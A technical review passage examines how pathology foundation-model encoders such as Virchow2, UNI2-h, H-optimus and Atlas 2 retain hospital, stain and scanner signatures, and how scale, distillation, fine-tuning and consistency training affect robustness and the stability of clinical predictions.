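Prov-GigaPath has the lowest entropy because 45 per cent of its slides show lung and 30 per cent show colon. Virchow's entropy is higher, although all its slides came from one institution. If entropy were calculated over institutions instead of tissue types, it would be 0 for Virchow and 4.81 for a dataset with 28 equally represented centres. UNI has the most diverse tissue of the four and the lowest robustness index, so tissue diversity is not enough to make the hospital signature less prominent.

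The scores also depend on how finely the researchers divide the body. The supplement lists about 175 anatomic sites for Virchow2, but the calculation seems to have used far fewer categories. Evenness is entropy divided by its maximum, log₂ of the number of categories, so Virchow2's published entropy of 3.97 and evenness of 0.86 imply about 25 categories.

Hospital entropy would be more relevant here, but it still wouldn't show whether different hospitals supplied the same kinds of tissue. Suppose 20 hospitals each supply 1,000 slides, and the collection is divided equally among 20 organs. In one version, each hospital supplies a different organ. In another, every hospital supplies 50 slides of every organ. Both versions have 20,000 slides, 20 institutions, and a value of 4.32 for both tissue entropy and hospital entropy. Only the second gives an encoder examples of the same organ prepared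 by different hospitals.

Conditional entropy captures this difference. It measures how much the hospital still varies among slides of the same tissue type:

*H*(hospital | tissue) = −Σₜ *p*(*t*) Σₕ *p*(*h* | *t*) log₂ *p*(*h* | *t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of slides showing tissue *t*, and *p*(*h* | *t*) is the share of those slides from hospital *h*. The result is 0 when each hospital supplies a different organ, and 4.32 when every hospital supplies every organ equally. TCGA lies in between, since many of its sites contributed only one cancer type. Developers could calculate this measure by counting slides by tissue type and by the laboratory that prepared them. A referral centre may supply scans of slides that another laboratory prepared.

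## Is the improvement due to scale or to the training method?

The training method seems to explain more of the improvement than network size does. Encoders with the same number of parameters score very differently on the robustness index, and a little extra training can raise a weak encoder's score close to those of the best. The effect of data volume is less clear, because encoders trained on more slides usually differ in other ways too. This evidence all comes from tissue slides and may not carry over to X-rays or MRI scans, which involve scanners but no stains.

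### Small and large networks from one developer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DaX*, trained two networks of different sizes within one framework. The smaller is a standard ViT-B with 86 million parameters, and the larger is a ViT-L with about 300 million. They started the larger network from an encoder of ordinary photographs and continued training it on 104,569 public slides. The larger network did better on average across 161 tasks from 44 datasets, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations, though the main text shows the gap only on a chart.

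This comparison measures only accuracy. Zhao and colleagues altered colour, brightness and focus during training to make the encoder less sensitive to differences between laboratories and scanners, but they report no test of whether the embeddings still reveal the hospital. Some of the gain in accuracy could come from the hospital signature. Their test splits kept each patient's slides together but not each hospital's, so in datasets with several hospitals, a downstream model could be trained and tested on slides with the same hospital's staining. The same arrangement inflated accuracy in the TCGA experiments by Howard and colleagues.

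Two encoders from Kaiko give some evidence about how scale affects hospital signatures. Besides the ViT-B/8 network trained on TCGA, Kaiko released a ViT-S/8 network with only 22 million parameters. In *Atlas 2*, the larger network had the better average task score, 62.9 out of 100 against 60.0. But its robustness index was lower on lymph nodes (0.15 against 0.27) and oesophageal cancer (0.90 against 0.92), and only slightly higher on TCGA (0.76 against 0.74). Nearly four times as many parameters improved the medical predictions without making the hospital less prominent overall. This is only one pair, and other training settings may have differed, but the result is consistent with larger encoders retaining hospital signatures.

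### Twelve encoders under stress

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) investigated whether increasing encoder size had stopped improving performance. They tested twelve pathology encoders and two ordinary image networks on four sets of tiles. For each set, they trained a linear classifier on frozen embeddings to distinguish cancer from other tissue.

They then altered the test tiles in eleven ways, including noise, compression, staining, blur and rotation. For each type of alteration, software searched for the version that harmed the prediction most within a set limit. Yajnik and colleagues repeated this with looser and looser limits, and summarised the results as

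PPI = ∫₀¹ AUROC(τ) dτ

where τ is the limit, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Perturbation Performance Index, or PPI, is therefore the average AUROC over all strengths of an alteration.

Noise, brightness changes and compression lowered scores the most, to about 0.4 to 0.6, or around chance. Scores were about 0.6 to 0.75 under staining changes and 0.8 to 1.0 under geometric changes such as rotation and blur. Larger encoders were only slightly more robust, with correlations between parameter count and average PPI of 0.15 to 0.55, depending on the dataset. The gains levelled off at roughly 300 to 600 million parameters.

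However, PPI depends on accuracy as well as stability. Suppose that, as the alterations get stronger, one encoder's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.52, while another's falls from 0.88 to 0.86, 0.81, 0.75 and 0.70. Both average 0.80, although the first drops by 0.46 and the second by only 0.18. An encoder can therefore raise its PPI by recognising cancer better, without becoming less sensitive to the alterations.

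The other test changed the split between training and test data. Yajnik and colleagues grouped each class of tiles into five clusters of similar embeddings and put whole clusters into separate folds, so that the classifier was tested on tiles unlike those it had trained on. Compared with random splits, average AUROC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another. The random split of the second dataset may have been too easy, because tiles from the same patients appeared in both the training and test data. Medium and large encoders typically lost about 0.07, while some smaller ones and the ordinary image networks lost up to 0.36.

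Size again had little relation to performance on these splits, with a correlation of 0.22 (p = 0.096). That p-value is consistent with about 56 data points, which suggests that the correlation pools results from 14 networks on four datasets. If so, differences in difficulty between the datasets may have weakened it. Yajnik and colleagues also report a slight decline above 600 million parameters, but the confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.16 to 0, so there may be no decline. Only three of the encoders have more than a billion parameters, and two of those come from Bioptimus. The results make a large benefit from further growth look unlikely, but they can't show that growth does harm.

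Yajnik and colleagues conclude that data quality and diversity matter more than parameter count. This is plausible, but they did not vary either while holding the rest constant. They also did not try to predict the hospital. The clusters in their second test might differ by hospital, but might equally differ by organ or cell density.

Such tests can give very different results from a test of robustness to hospital differences. Phikon-v2 ranked among the most robust encoders under the eleven alterations, yet it has one of the lowest scores on PathoROB, including 0.02 on lymph nodes. One reason may be that the linear classifier learned to give little weight to hospital features, which a nearest-neighbour search can't do. Altering one tile is also a much narrower change than preparing the tissue at another hospital.

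### Small networks with large teachers

Distillation gives a better test of how much size matters. It trains a smaller student encoder to reproduce the outputs of a large, already trained teacher, whereas in ordinary DINOv2 training the teacher and student learn together.

In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues distilled H-optimus-0, an encoder with 1.1 billion parameters, into H0-mini, which has 86 million. As in DINOv2, H0-mini learns to match H-optimus-0's probabilities for each prototype while seeing a differently altered view of the same tile. A second loss does the same for small patches within each view.

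H0-mini is useful here because it resembles Phikon. Both have the ViT-B design and were trained on the same 43 million tiles from 6,093 TCGA slides, but Phikon was trained from scratch and H0-mini was distilled from H-optimus-0. Filiot and colleagues used the repeated scans in PLISM to search for a tile's counterpart on a slide from a different scanner. The counterpart ranked in the top ten 86 per cent of the time with H0-mini and 13 per cent with Phikon. With a different stain, the figures were 32 and 2 per cent. H0-mini was also more accurate on both task benchmarks in the study.

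The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Phikon learned to fill in hidden patches while H0-mini learned to match visible ones. But the two models are the same size and were trained on the same slides, so neither size nor slides can explain the difference.

*Atlas 2* reports results for two more students, Atlas 2-B and Atlas 2-S. The table shows their PathoROB scores beside those of the teachers and two encoders trained without a larger teacher.

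| Encoder | Parameters | Larger teacher | Lymph nodes | TCGA | Oesophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiko ViT-S/8 | 22 million | None | 0.265 | 0.740 | 0.918 |
| Atlas 2-S | 22 million | Atlas 2 | 0.845 | 0.803 | 0.958 |
| Phikon | 86 million | None | 0.011 | 0.623 | 0.795 |
| H0-mini | 86 million | H-optimus-0 | 0.718 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Atlas 2-B | 86 million | Atlas 2 | 0.873 | 0.832 | 0.955 |
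| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | None | 0.705 | 0.812 | 0.918 |
| Atlas 2 | 2 billion | None | 0.940 | 0.879 | 0.964 |

Among encoders with 86 million parameters, the lymph-node index ranges from 0.01 to 0.87. Among those with 22 million, it ranges from 0.27 to 0.85 in the table, and an older encoder with the same ViT-S/8 design scored only 0.04. Atlas 2 has about 90 times as many parameters as Atlas 2-S, but its lymph-node index is only 0.10 higher. Averaged over the three datasets, Atlas 2-S scores slightly above Virchow2, which is almost 30 times as large.

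A small network can therefore hold a representation that depends more on tissue than on hospital, which suggests that a robust encoder doesn't need billions of parameters to store one. But a student, unlike an ordinary encoder, learns from a teacher's outputs. H0-mini was trained on only 6,093 slides, while its teacher was trained on more than half a million. A large network may still be needed to learn the representation from unlabelled slides, or to do so in a reasonable time.

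Separating the effect of scale from that of the training method would require training a network the size of Atlas 2-S on the same 5.5 million slides without a teacher. If it matched the distilled version, size would hardly matter, but if its score fell back towards the Kaiko encoder's, the large teacher would have been essential.

Within the Atlas family, larger models still score somewhat higher on PathoROB, with an average index of 0.93 for Atlas 2, 0.89 for Atlas 2-B and 0.87 for Atlas 2-S. But on the repeated-scan benchmark, both students scored higher than their teacher. H0-mini also retrieved tiles across scanners more often than H-optimus-0 did (86 against 74 per cent). A small network may have too little capacity to copy the teacher's response to faint technical traces. Training the student to match the teacher across differently coloured views may also average out some of that response.

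Part of the students' advantage on repeated scans could come from less detailed embeddings, since the Atlas 2 benchmark score includes cosine similarity. As Filiot and colleagues point out, even a poor encoder can score high on that measure. PLIP's embeddings of the same tissue on two scanners had a similarity of 0.92, the same as H0-mini's, but PLIP put the right tile in the top ten only 5 per cent of the time. H0-mini did well on both measures, so a lack of detail can't explain its result.

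The benefit also extended to some predictions. Filiot and colleagues trained simple models to detect inherited *BRCA* mutations, then compared their outputs for differently stained or scanned slides of the same tumour. In one French cohort, the agreement score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 with H0-mini and 0.42 with its teacher. H0-mini's predictions were also slightly more accurate.

### Further training of finished encoders

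Comparing each encoder before and after fine-tuning comes closest to a causal experiment, because only the extra training is new. The architecture, number of parameters and original slides stay the same.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* applied one fine-tuning recipe to ten encoders. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every encoder improved. None of the five hospitals in the lymph-node data had contributed to the fine-tuning, so the encoders weren't merely learning those hospitals' stains. The developers haven't disclosed the recipe or how much data it used. A large and varied set of new slides could have produced some of the gain, in which case the improvement would be partly due to data volume.

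*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* largely avoids that problem by describing its method in full. The researchers froze seven encoders and trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, inside each one. The adapters made up less than 5 per cent of the network. The images came from PLISM's 91 slides, all made at one institution. The researchers trained on 50 combinations of scanner and stain and tested on the other 41. At each step, the network saw 900 pieces of tissue under two of the training combinations and had to match the two images of each piece.

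The best versions came after only 100 to 200 steps. At 1,800 images a step, that is between 180,000 and 360,000 images, fewer than the roughly 814,000 available for training. Five encoders appear in both studies, so their results can be compared directly:

| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Original index | After undisclosed recipe | After training on matched scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
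| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | Over 500,000 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Before fine-tuning, Virchow2, which was pretrained on 3.1 million slides, had an index 0.10 higher than Midnight-12k, which was pretrained on far fewer. Either fine-tuning procedure eliminated the gap, so a high index evidently doesn't require pretraining on millions of slides.

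Pretraining may also affect the index. After the undisclosed recipe, Phikon still had by far the lowest average index of the ten encoders, at 0.63, and its lymph-node index was only 0.24. Its size can't be the reason, because two other encoders with the same ViT-B design reached 0.84 and 0.87 on the lymph nodes. Those two started at 0.72 and 0.67, so the quality of the original encoder may matter, although Phikon-v2 rose from 0.02 to 0.70.

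The study of matched scans varied the weighting of examples, the make-up of batches and the size of the adapters, but it also lacked a useful control: training on the same slides with ordinary pairs, in which both views come from one scan. Some of the benefit could therefore come from PLISM's unusual range of stains rather than from the matching.

They also used the robustness index to decide when to stop training, which biases the final scores upwards. The bias is probably small compared with gains of 0.05 to 0.37, because they chose among only a handful of versions of each encoder. Tests on 41 unseen combinations of scanner and stain support this. Across scanners, the encoders ranked the right tile first 75 to 98 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and over 99 per cent afterwards. Across stains, this rose from 56–83 per cent to 88–93 per cent. However, these tests used the same pieces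 of tissue as training, so they don't show how the encoders perform on new tissue.

The index probably rose because the site signal became weaker, not because the biological signal became stronger. After training on matched scans, nearest-neighbour voting identified the biological class about as accurately as before, with average changes between −0.005 and +0.003. A much stronger biological signal would probably have improved this accuracy too, although some encoders had little room to improve.

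Neither study reports a linear probe for the site, so neither shows that hospital signatures were removed. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that, in the original H-optimus-0, a change of scanner shifted the embeddings of many tiles in roughly the same direction. Fine-tuning raised a retrieval score across scanners from 0.91 to 0.99, but a linear probe might still detect a small remaining shift.

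### The effect on accuracy

Weakening site features mostly didn't make medical predictions worse, which suggests that those features weren't helping encoders describe tissue. Under the undisclosed recipe, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and nine of the ten encoders improved. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten improved. On a collection of tile-level tasks, eight encoders improved, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse.

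The gains from matched scans were similar. AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks increased by 0.009 to 0.038, and predictions of gene activity improved slightly for all seven encoders. According to the paper with the undisclosed recipe, scanner and stain differences may act as noise for downstream models, and reducing it may make the biology easier to learn.

Some results got worse after training on matched scans. Four of the seven encoders gave less well-calibrated predictions, meaning that the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies less closely. Accuracy also fell on a set of TCGA tiles in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. This drop has two possible explanations. Many TCGA sites contributed only one cancer type, so classifiers may have lost the shortcut of using the hospital signature to guess the cancer type. The training could also have made the encoders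 ignore real biological differences, because PLISM's different stains are on neighbouring slices of tissue and the encoders were trained to treat those slices as identical. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A test on TCGA with whole hospitals held out would help, because losing the shortcut should have little effect on accuracy there.

### Half a million slides from one laboratory

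HERO, an encoder from the American company Caris Life Sciences, offers a different kind of evidence about data volume. Its developers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter network on about 575,000 slides from one laboratory, digitised on three scanner platforms. *HERO* reports robustness indices of 0.836 on lymph nodes, 0.884 on TCGA and 0.956 on oesophageal cancer. Its average of 0.892 was the highest of the seven encoders compared, which did not include Atlas 2.

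The other six encoders' averages rank in the same order as their slide counts, from 0.47 for Phikon-v2 with 60,000 slides to 0.86 for Virchow2 with 3.1 million. A straight line through those six, with slides on a logarithmic scale, rises by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in slides. The line predicts an average of about 0.74 for HERO's 575,000 slides, and HERO scores about 0.15 higher. An encoder on the line would need about 2.7 million slides to match HERO.

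The seven encoders also differ in size. Comparing HERO only with others that have 1.1 billion parameters removes that difference:

| Encoder with 1.1 billion parameters | Pretraining slides | Average robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.63 |
| H-optimus-0 | Over 500,000 | 0.81 |
| HERO | About 575,000 | 0.89 |
| H-optimus-1 | Over 1 million | 0.81 |

HERO and H-optimus-0 are close in both size and slide count, yet they differ by 0.08. Doubling the number of slides from H-optimus-0 to H-optimus-1 made almost no difference. That leaves the choice of slides and the training method as the most likely causes of HERO's lead.

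HERO's developers selected their training tiles carefully. Large specimens produce many tiles, so samples from the female genital tract made up 7 per cent of the slides but 27 per cent of the tiles. To stop common patterns from dominating, the developers sorted 1.126 billion tiles into 10,000 clusters by appearance and limited how many could come from each one. If *n*꜀ is the number of tiles in cluster *c*, the number chosen was

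*q*꜀ = min(*n*꜀, *L*)

with the limit *L* set so that the total came to 500 million. Small clusters kept all their tiles, and large ones lost the excess.

HERO's developers describe limiting the common clusters as balancing morphology, but it may also have balanced stains. They made the clusters with a version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs. Grisi and colleagues found that the hospital a lymph-node tile came from can be identified from such an encoder's embeddings 91 per cent of the time, so some clusters could reflect unusual staining as well as unusual tissue. Limiting the common clusters would then give rarer stains a larger share of the training data. HERO's training also varied the strength of each dye separately, which should make staining a less reliable clue for matching views.

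*HERO* doesn't isolate the effect of any of these choices, as its developers acknowledge. They cite an earlier report that variety across slides matters more to learning than the number of tiles taken from each, but their own comparison with other encoders doesn't test this. Measuring what the selection contributed would require training a second HERO on 500 million tiles drawn at random from the same archive.

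## Do clinical predictions still change with the laboratory or scanner?

Clinical predictions still change with the laboratory or scanner. When Henriksen and colleagues tested models that predict survival from bowel cancer, changing the slide or scanner changed the same patient's predicted prognosis in 9 to 25 per cent of comparisons, depending on the encoder. Newer and larger encoders were not reliably more consistent. A model can diagnose well on one scanner and still give different answers on another, so accuracy at a familiar hospital is a poor measure of consistency.

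### How accuracy can rise while predictions stay unstable

A simple downstream model multiplies each number in an embedding *x* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*s* = *w*·*x* + *b*

If a scanner adds the same offset δ to every embedding, every score moves by *w*·δ. When all the training slides come from that scanner, training absorbs this shift into the constant *b*, and it does no harm. If the hospital then buys a scanner with a different offset δ′, every score moves by *w*·(δ′ − δ), and training has done nothing to keep that shift small. This can happen without any correlation between scanner and disease in the training data, so predictions can be unstable even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut.

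Real offsets can be nearly this simple, like the scanner shift in H-optimus-0 that *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reported.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, half of them ill, and classes any score above 0 as positive. Scores vary around +1 for the ill and −1 for the healthy, with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right for 84 per cent of patients, with an AUROC of 0.92. A new scanner then adds 0.5 to every score. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC on the new scanner is still 0.92. But 121 patients change from negative to positive, of whom 75 are healthy and 46 are ill. The 46 corrections partly offset the 75 new errors, so accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points. The predicted probabilities also become too high. If they were right on the old scanner, a patient with a 50 per cent risk is now given a risk of 73 per cent.

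A change of scanner can make a model less accurate, make its probabilities wrong (a loss of calibration), or change the decision for individual patients. An AUROC calculated separately for each scanner can fail to show the last two at all.

A better encoder reduces scanner-related changes in prediction by less than its gain in accuracy suggests. If an older encoder had placed the two groups at +0.75 and −0.75, the model would have been right for 77 per cent of patients on the old scanner, and the same shift would have changed the class of 148 patients, or 15 per cent. The newer encoder is 7 points more accurate, but the shift still changes the class of 12 per cent of patients.

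Scanning one glass slide on several devices is the cleanest way to measure this instability, because only the scanning changes. Researchers can identify conflicting predictions without knowing the correct diagnosis, but they miss the effects of anything that happens before the slide reaches the scanner. Altering images with software, as Yajnik and colleagues did, also keeps the tissue fixed, but it covers only the changes that the programmers chose. Researchers use training sets that deliberately link disease to hospital to test instead how readily a model learns a shortcut.

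### Six scans of each bowel cancer

Henriksen and colleagues filled part of that gap by adding a second section of each tumour from another laboratory. In total, they used 27,042 scans from 6,155 patients to test eight encoders on predicting survival from bowel cancer and predicting whether an early tumour had spread to the lymph nodes.

To predict survival, they trained on 1,138 patients with clearly good or clearly poor outcomes from four British and Norwegian groups. The downstream network learns how much attention to give each tile, combines the tiles using those weights, and outputs a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a poor prognosis. Because results vary between training runs, they trained 20 models for each encoder and setting.

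The test patients came from a British drug trial, and most had six scans. For these patients, a British laboratory stained and scanned one section of the tumour, and a Norwegian laboratory stained a second section and scanned it on five devices. The six scans make 15 pairs, of which ten compare scanners on the same slide and five also differ in tissue section, thickness and stain. Classification agreement is the share of patients who get the same prognosis from both scans, averaged over all the pairs.

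| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Scanner identified | Agreement, survival | Concordance, survival | Agreement, lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 100.0% | 82% | 0.42 | 80% |
| UNI | 100,000 | Over 99.8% | 86% | 0.61 | 75% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 99.2% | 85% | 0.55 | 86% |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 | Over 99.8% | 90% | 0.44 | 84% |
| H-optimus-0 | Over 500,000 | Over 99.8% | 90% | 0.48 | 85% |
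| H-optimus-1 | Over 1 million | Over 99.8% | 91% | 0.68 | 85% |
| Hibou-L | Over 1.1 million | 98.6% | 75% | 0.38 | 83% |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | Over 99.8% | 91% | 0.68 | 80% |

Even 91 per cent agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Henriksen and colleagues note that the models often gave uniformly high scores within a narrow range. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on patients with good and poor outcomes, was only 55 to 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The models probably put most patients in the same class, which raises agreement by chance. If two unrelated sets of predictions each give 90 per cent of patients a poor prognosis, they will still agree for 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of patients.

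Concordance doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold. For scores *x* and *y* from two scans of each patient, it is

2 Cov(*x*, *y*) / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²]

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each set. It reaches 1 only when the two sets are identical. If both scans ranked the patients identically but one added a full standard deviation to every score, the concordance would be 2/3. The best encoders in the table are at about that level, and H-optimus-0 is well below it despite its 90 per cent agreement.

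The size of the pretraining collection seems to matter for survival but not for lymph nodes. On survival, the rank correlation between slide count and agreement is about 0.5, and it rises to 0.96 without Hibou-L. On lymph nodes, it is close to zero with or without Hibou-L, and Virchow2, which was pretrained on the most slides, has the second-lowest agreement. Comparisons between successive versions of a model are also mixed. H-optimus-1 was clearly more stable than H-optimus-0 on survival but not on lymph nodes. UNI2-h did better than UNI on lymph nodes, while on survival it had higher agreement but lower concordance.

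### Recognising the scanner in new patients

The "scanner identified" column comes from a linear probe. Henriksen and colleagues averaged the tile embeddings of each scan and trained a classifier on a different trial, with over 1,000 patients, to identify the scanner. They tested it on the patients from the survival test. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, but the classifier was right more than 99.8 per cent of the time for six of the eight encoders, including Virchow2, UNI2-h and H-optimus-1, which are among the largest and newest.

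The scanner's signature therefore carries over to patients the classifier has never seen. It may not carry over to another hospital's scanner of the same model, because one Norwegian institute made all of these scans. Identifying the scanner is also easier from an average of thousands of tiles than from a single tile, because averaging removes much of the variation in tissue.

Yet the probe's results don't indicate which predictions are unstable. The probe identified the scanner least often from Hibou-L's embeddings, but the survival predictions made from them changed most. The probe doesn't measure how much weight the downstream model puts on the scanner's offset.

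*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) reported a similar problem before pathology foundation models were common. The study trained networks to find dividing cells in images of 200 breast cancers, taken with four scanners. Networks trained on images from one scanner had an F1 score of 0.683 on images from that scanner and 0.325 on images from another. (F1 is 1 when a network finds every dividing cell and raises no false alarms.) A standard measure of the difference between the scanners' images did not reflect the drop.

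### Training the same embeddings for consistency

Henriksen and colleagues then left the encoders alone and changed how they trained the downstream network. They had scanned most of the training slides on two devices, so they could match each tile with its counterpart and penalise differences:

loss = classification + λ × embedding + λ × score

The embedding term pulls together the network's representations of the same piece of tissue on two scanners and pushes apart its representations of different patients on the same scanner. The score term is the squared difference between the final predictions for the two scans. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. Setting it too high can make the model useless, because a model can be perfectly consistent by giving every patient the same score. In the experiments, very high weights reduced accuracy, and the best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150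 depending on the encoder and the task.

The table gives the range of averages across the eight encoders. Inconsistency is the typical spread of scores for one patient, divided by the spread across all scans in the dataset used for tuning. The c-index is the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner.

| | Ordinary training | Training for consistency |
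|---|---|---|
| Survival: inconsistency | 0.31–0.65 | 0.13–0.23 |
| Survival: agreement | 75–91% | 91–95% |
| Survival: concordance | 0.38–0.68 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Survival: c-index | 0.65–0.69 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Survival: balanced accuracy | 55–59% | 60–65% |
| Lymph nodes: agreement | 75–86% | 92–97% |
| Lymph nodes: AUROC | 0.63–0.72 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Lymph nodes: balanced accuracy | 60–66% | 56–69% |

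The survival results are convincing. Balanced accuracy rose for all eight encoders, so the models didn't become consistent merely by giving everyone the same prognosis. The gains also extended to three scanners and a British laboratory that had supplied no scans for training. (Those three scanners weren't entirely new, since the researchers had used scans from all five to choose λ and decide when to stop training.)

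The lymph-node results are more mixed. With Virchow2, agreement rose from 80 to 97 per cent and AUROC from 0.63 to 0.73, but balanced accuracy fell from 60 to 56 per cent. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.73 should allow a balanced accuracy of about 67 per cent with a well-placed threshold. The 0.5 threshold was evidently wrong for this model, and agreement may have risen partly because most patients fell on one side of it. A hospital would have to choose a new threshold before using the model.

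The encoders and training slides were the same in both conditions, so the embeddings must already have contained enough biological information for steadier and somewhat better predictions. Ordinary training had also given weight to differences in laboratory or scanner technique. Some of the gain in accuracy could simply come from restraining the network, since almost any penalty that does so can help when there are only about 1,100 patients to train on.

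Ordinary training may have led the network to use the laboratory's technique because it helped predict survival. In the group whose slides came from Oxford, 13 per cent of the training patients died of their cancer, compared with 33 per cent in a group from Gloucester whose slides the Norwegian institute had prepared. The scanner couldn't predict survival, because the survival training set had scans of every slide from both devices. Nobody has tested whether the network used the difference in preparation to predict survival.

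Most of the improvement came from penalising differences in the final score. With the score term alone, inconsistency in survival predictions fell to between 0.10 and 0.23, but with the embedding term alone it was still 0.26 to 0.41. Henriksen and colleagues suggest that later layers can amplify a small remaining difference between scanners if it helps to predict the training labels. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) had found scanner bias in every encoder they tested and tried to reduce it by matching embeddings across scanners. Henriksen and colleagues see the same limits in that work. An encoder with a weaker signature therefore won't necessarily produce stable predictions.

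One argument for leaving the signature in the encoder, cited by Henriksen and colleagues, is that an encoder should keep as much information as possible, because a detail irrelevant to one task may matter for another. Correcting the downstream model leaves that information in the encoder, but the correction must be repeated for every task, and it works best when a laboratory can scan its training slides twice.

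### Good rankings with the wrong probabilities

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, measured calibration directly. They scanned each of 384 breast-cancer slides, one per patient from a single Stockholm hospital, on five scanners from three manufacturers. Two of the scanners were the same Hamamatsu model, which made them a useful control, and their images were indistinguishable by eye. The study tested 14 encoders, including Virchow2, UNI2-h, H-optimus-1 and, as a baseline, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs.

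They first examined the embeddings without any diagnosis. They averaged each slide's tile embeddings and checked whether the closest match among another scanner's 384 slides was the same slide. They also checked whether patients who looked alike on one scanner still looked alike on another. Most encoders carried a pronounced scanner signature that distorted both comparisons.

Then they trained models on breast cancers from TCGA to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment, and tested the models on all five sets of scans. AUROC mostly stayed about the same from scanner to scanner, but the predicted probabilities shifted, as in the example of the 1,000 patients. A hospital that sends everyone above a fixed probability for further tests would send different people after changing its scanner, even though the model ranked patients as well as before.

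The downstream model was trained on TCGA slides from more than 40 sites, so varied training slides weren't enough to prevent these shifts. Differences in the encoders' size, age and amount of pretraining data didn't explain which encoders were most robust. Thiringer and colleagues found that none of the 14 encoders was reliably robust.

CONCH and CONCH v1.5, the two vision-language encoders, seemed to have an advantage, though they weren't among the best at the medical predictions. Thiringer and colleagues link this advantage to more diverse training data. But two such encoders are too few to tell whether it comes from that diversity or from learning from captions.

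If a new scanner shifts every score by about the same amount, a hospital can correct most of the error by rescanning some old slides and adjusting the constant *b*. Adjusting *b* won't work if the shift varies from patient to patient, as it would if the scanner affected dense tissue more than fat. Making the encoder less sensitive to scanners doesn't guarantee good probabilities, as the calibration losses in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* showed.

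### Soft-tissue tumours from 74 institutions

Other studies have found large losses of accuracy, though usually in designs where more than the scanner changed. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour and look-alike. All the training slides came from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital near London, which had stained and scanned them on one type of device. They tested the classifiers on 280 more slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained by 74 institutions. The scanner make was the same throughout. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

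| Encoder | Home laboratory | 74 institutions | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI2-h | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

UNI2-h was the most accurate encoder at the home hospital but only third elsewhere. CONCH v1.5 and Path Foundation, a smaller encoder from Google, were within three points of the leader at the home hospital but more than ten behind the leader elsewhere. Testing at one hospital would have missed this. All six pathology encoders still lost far less accuracy than ResNet-50, so pretraining on tissue helps considerably. Newer pathology encoders had no clear advantage over older ones. UNI2-h lost more accuracy than Virchow, which is about 16 months older.

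The outside slides came from different patients, and some may have been harder to diagnose. But the home laboratory had stained about one in nine slides in the collection that supplied the outside test set, so the loss on slides stained elsewhere may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

Chai and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect in a smaller experiment. They scanned eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained in their own laboratory, on three makes of scanner. For each encoder they trained three classifiers, one per make, and tested all three on slides from the usual Aperio scanner. TITAN and UNI2-h did well whichever scanner produced the training images. Virchow, PRISM and CONCH v1.5 lost accuracy when the training images came from another make.

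Virchow was therefore the most robust to foreign stains but handled foreign scanners poorly, while UNI2-h showed the opposite pattern. If this holds up in larger tests, hospitals won't be able to predict a model's performance from a single robustness score. The accuracy losses in the table occurred without any change of scanner make, so Chai and colleagues' own results only partly support their claim that the scanner is a dominant source of lost accuracy.

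Chai and colleagues also sent sections of one tumour of each kind to 30 British laboratories for staining. On a t-SNE map of UNI2-h's embeddings, each diagnosis split into three sub-clusters, one per scanner, but the laboratories looked well mixed. For TITAN, which represents the whole slide instead of single tiles, even the scanners mostly overlapped. They take this as a sign of robustness to staining. But a two-dimensional map is weak evidence of robustness, especially when the same encoder lost almost ten points on slides from other laboratories.

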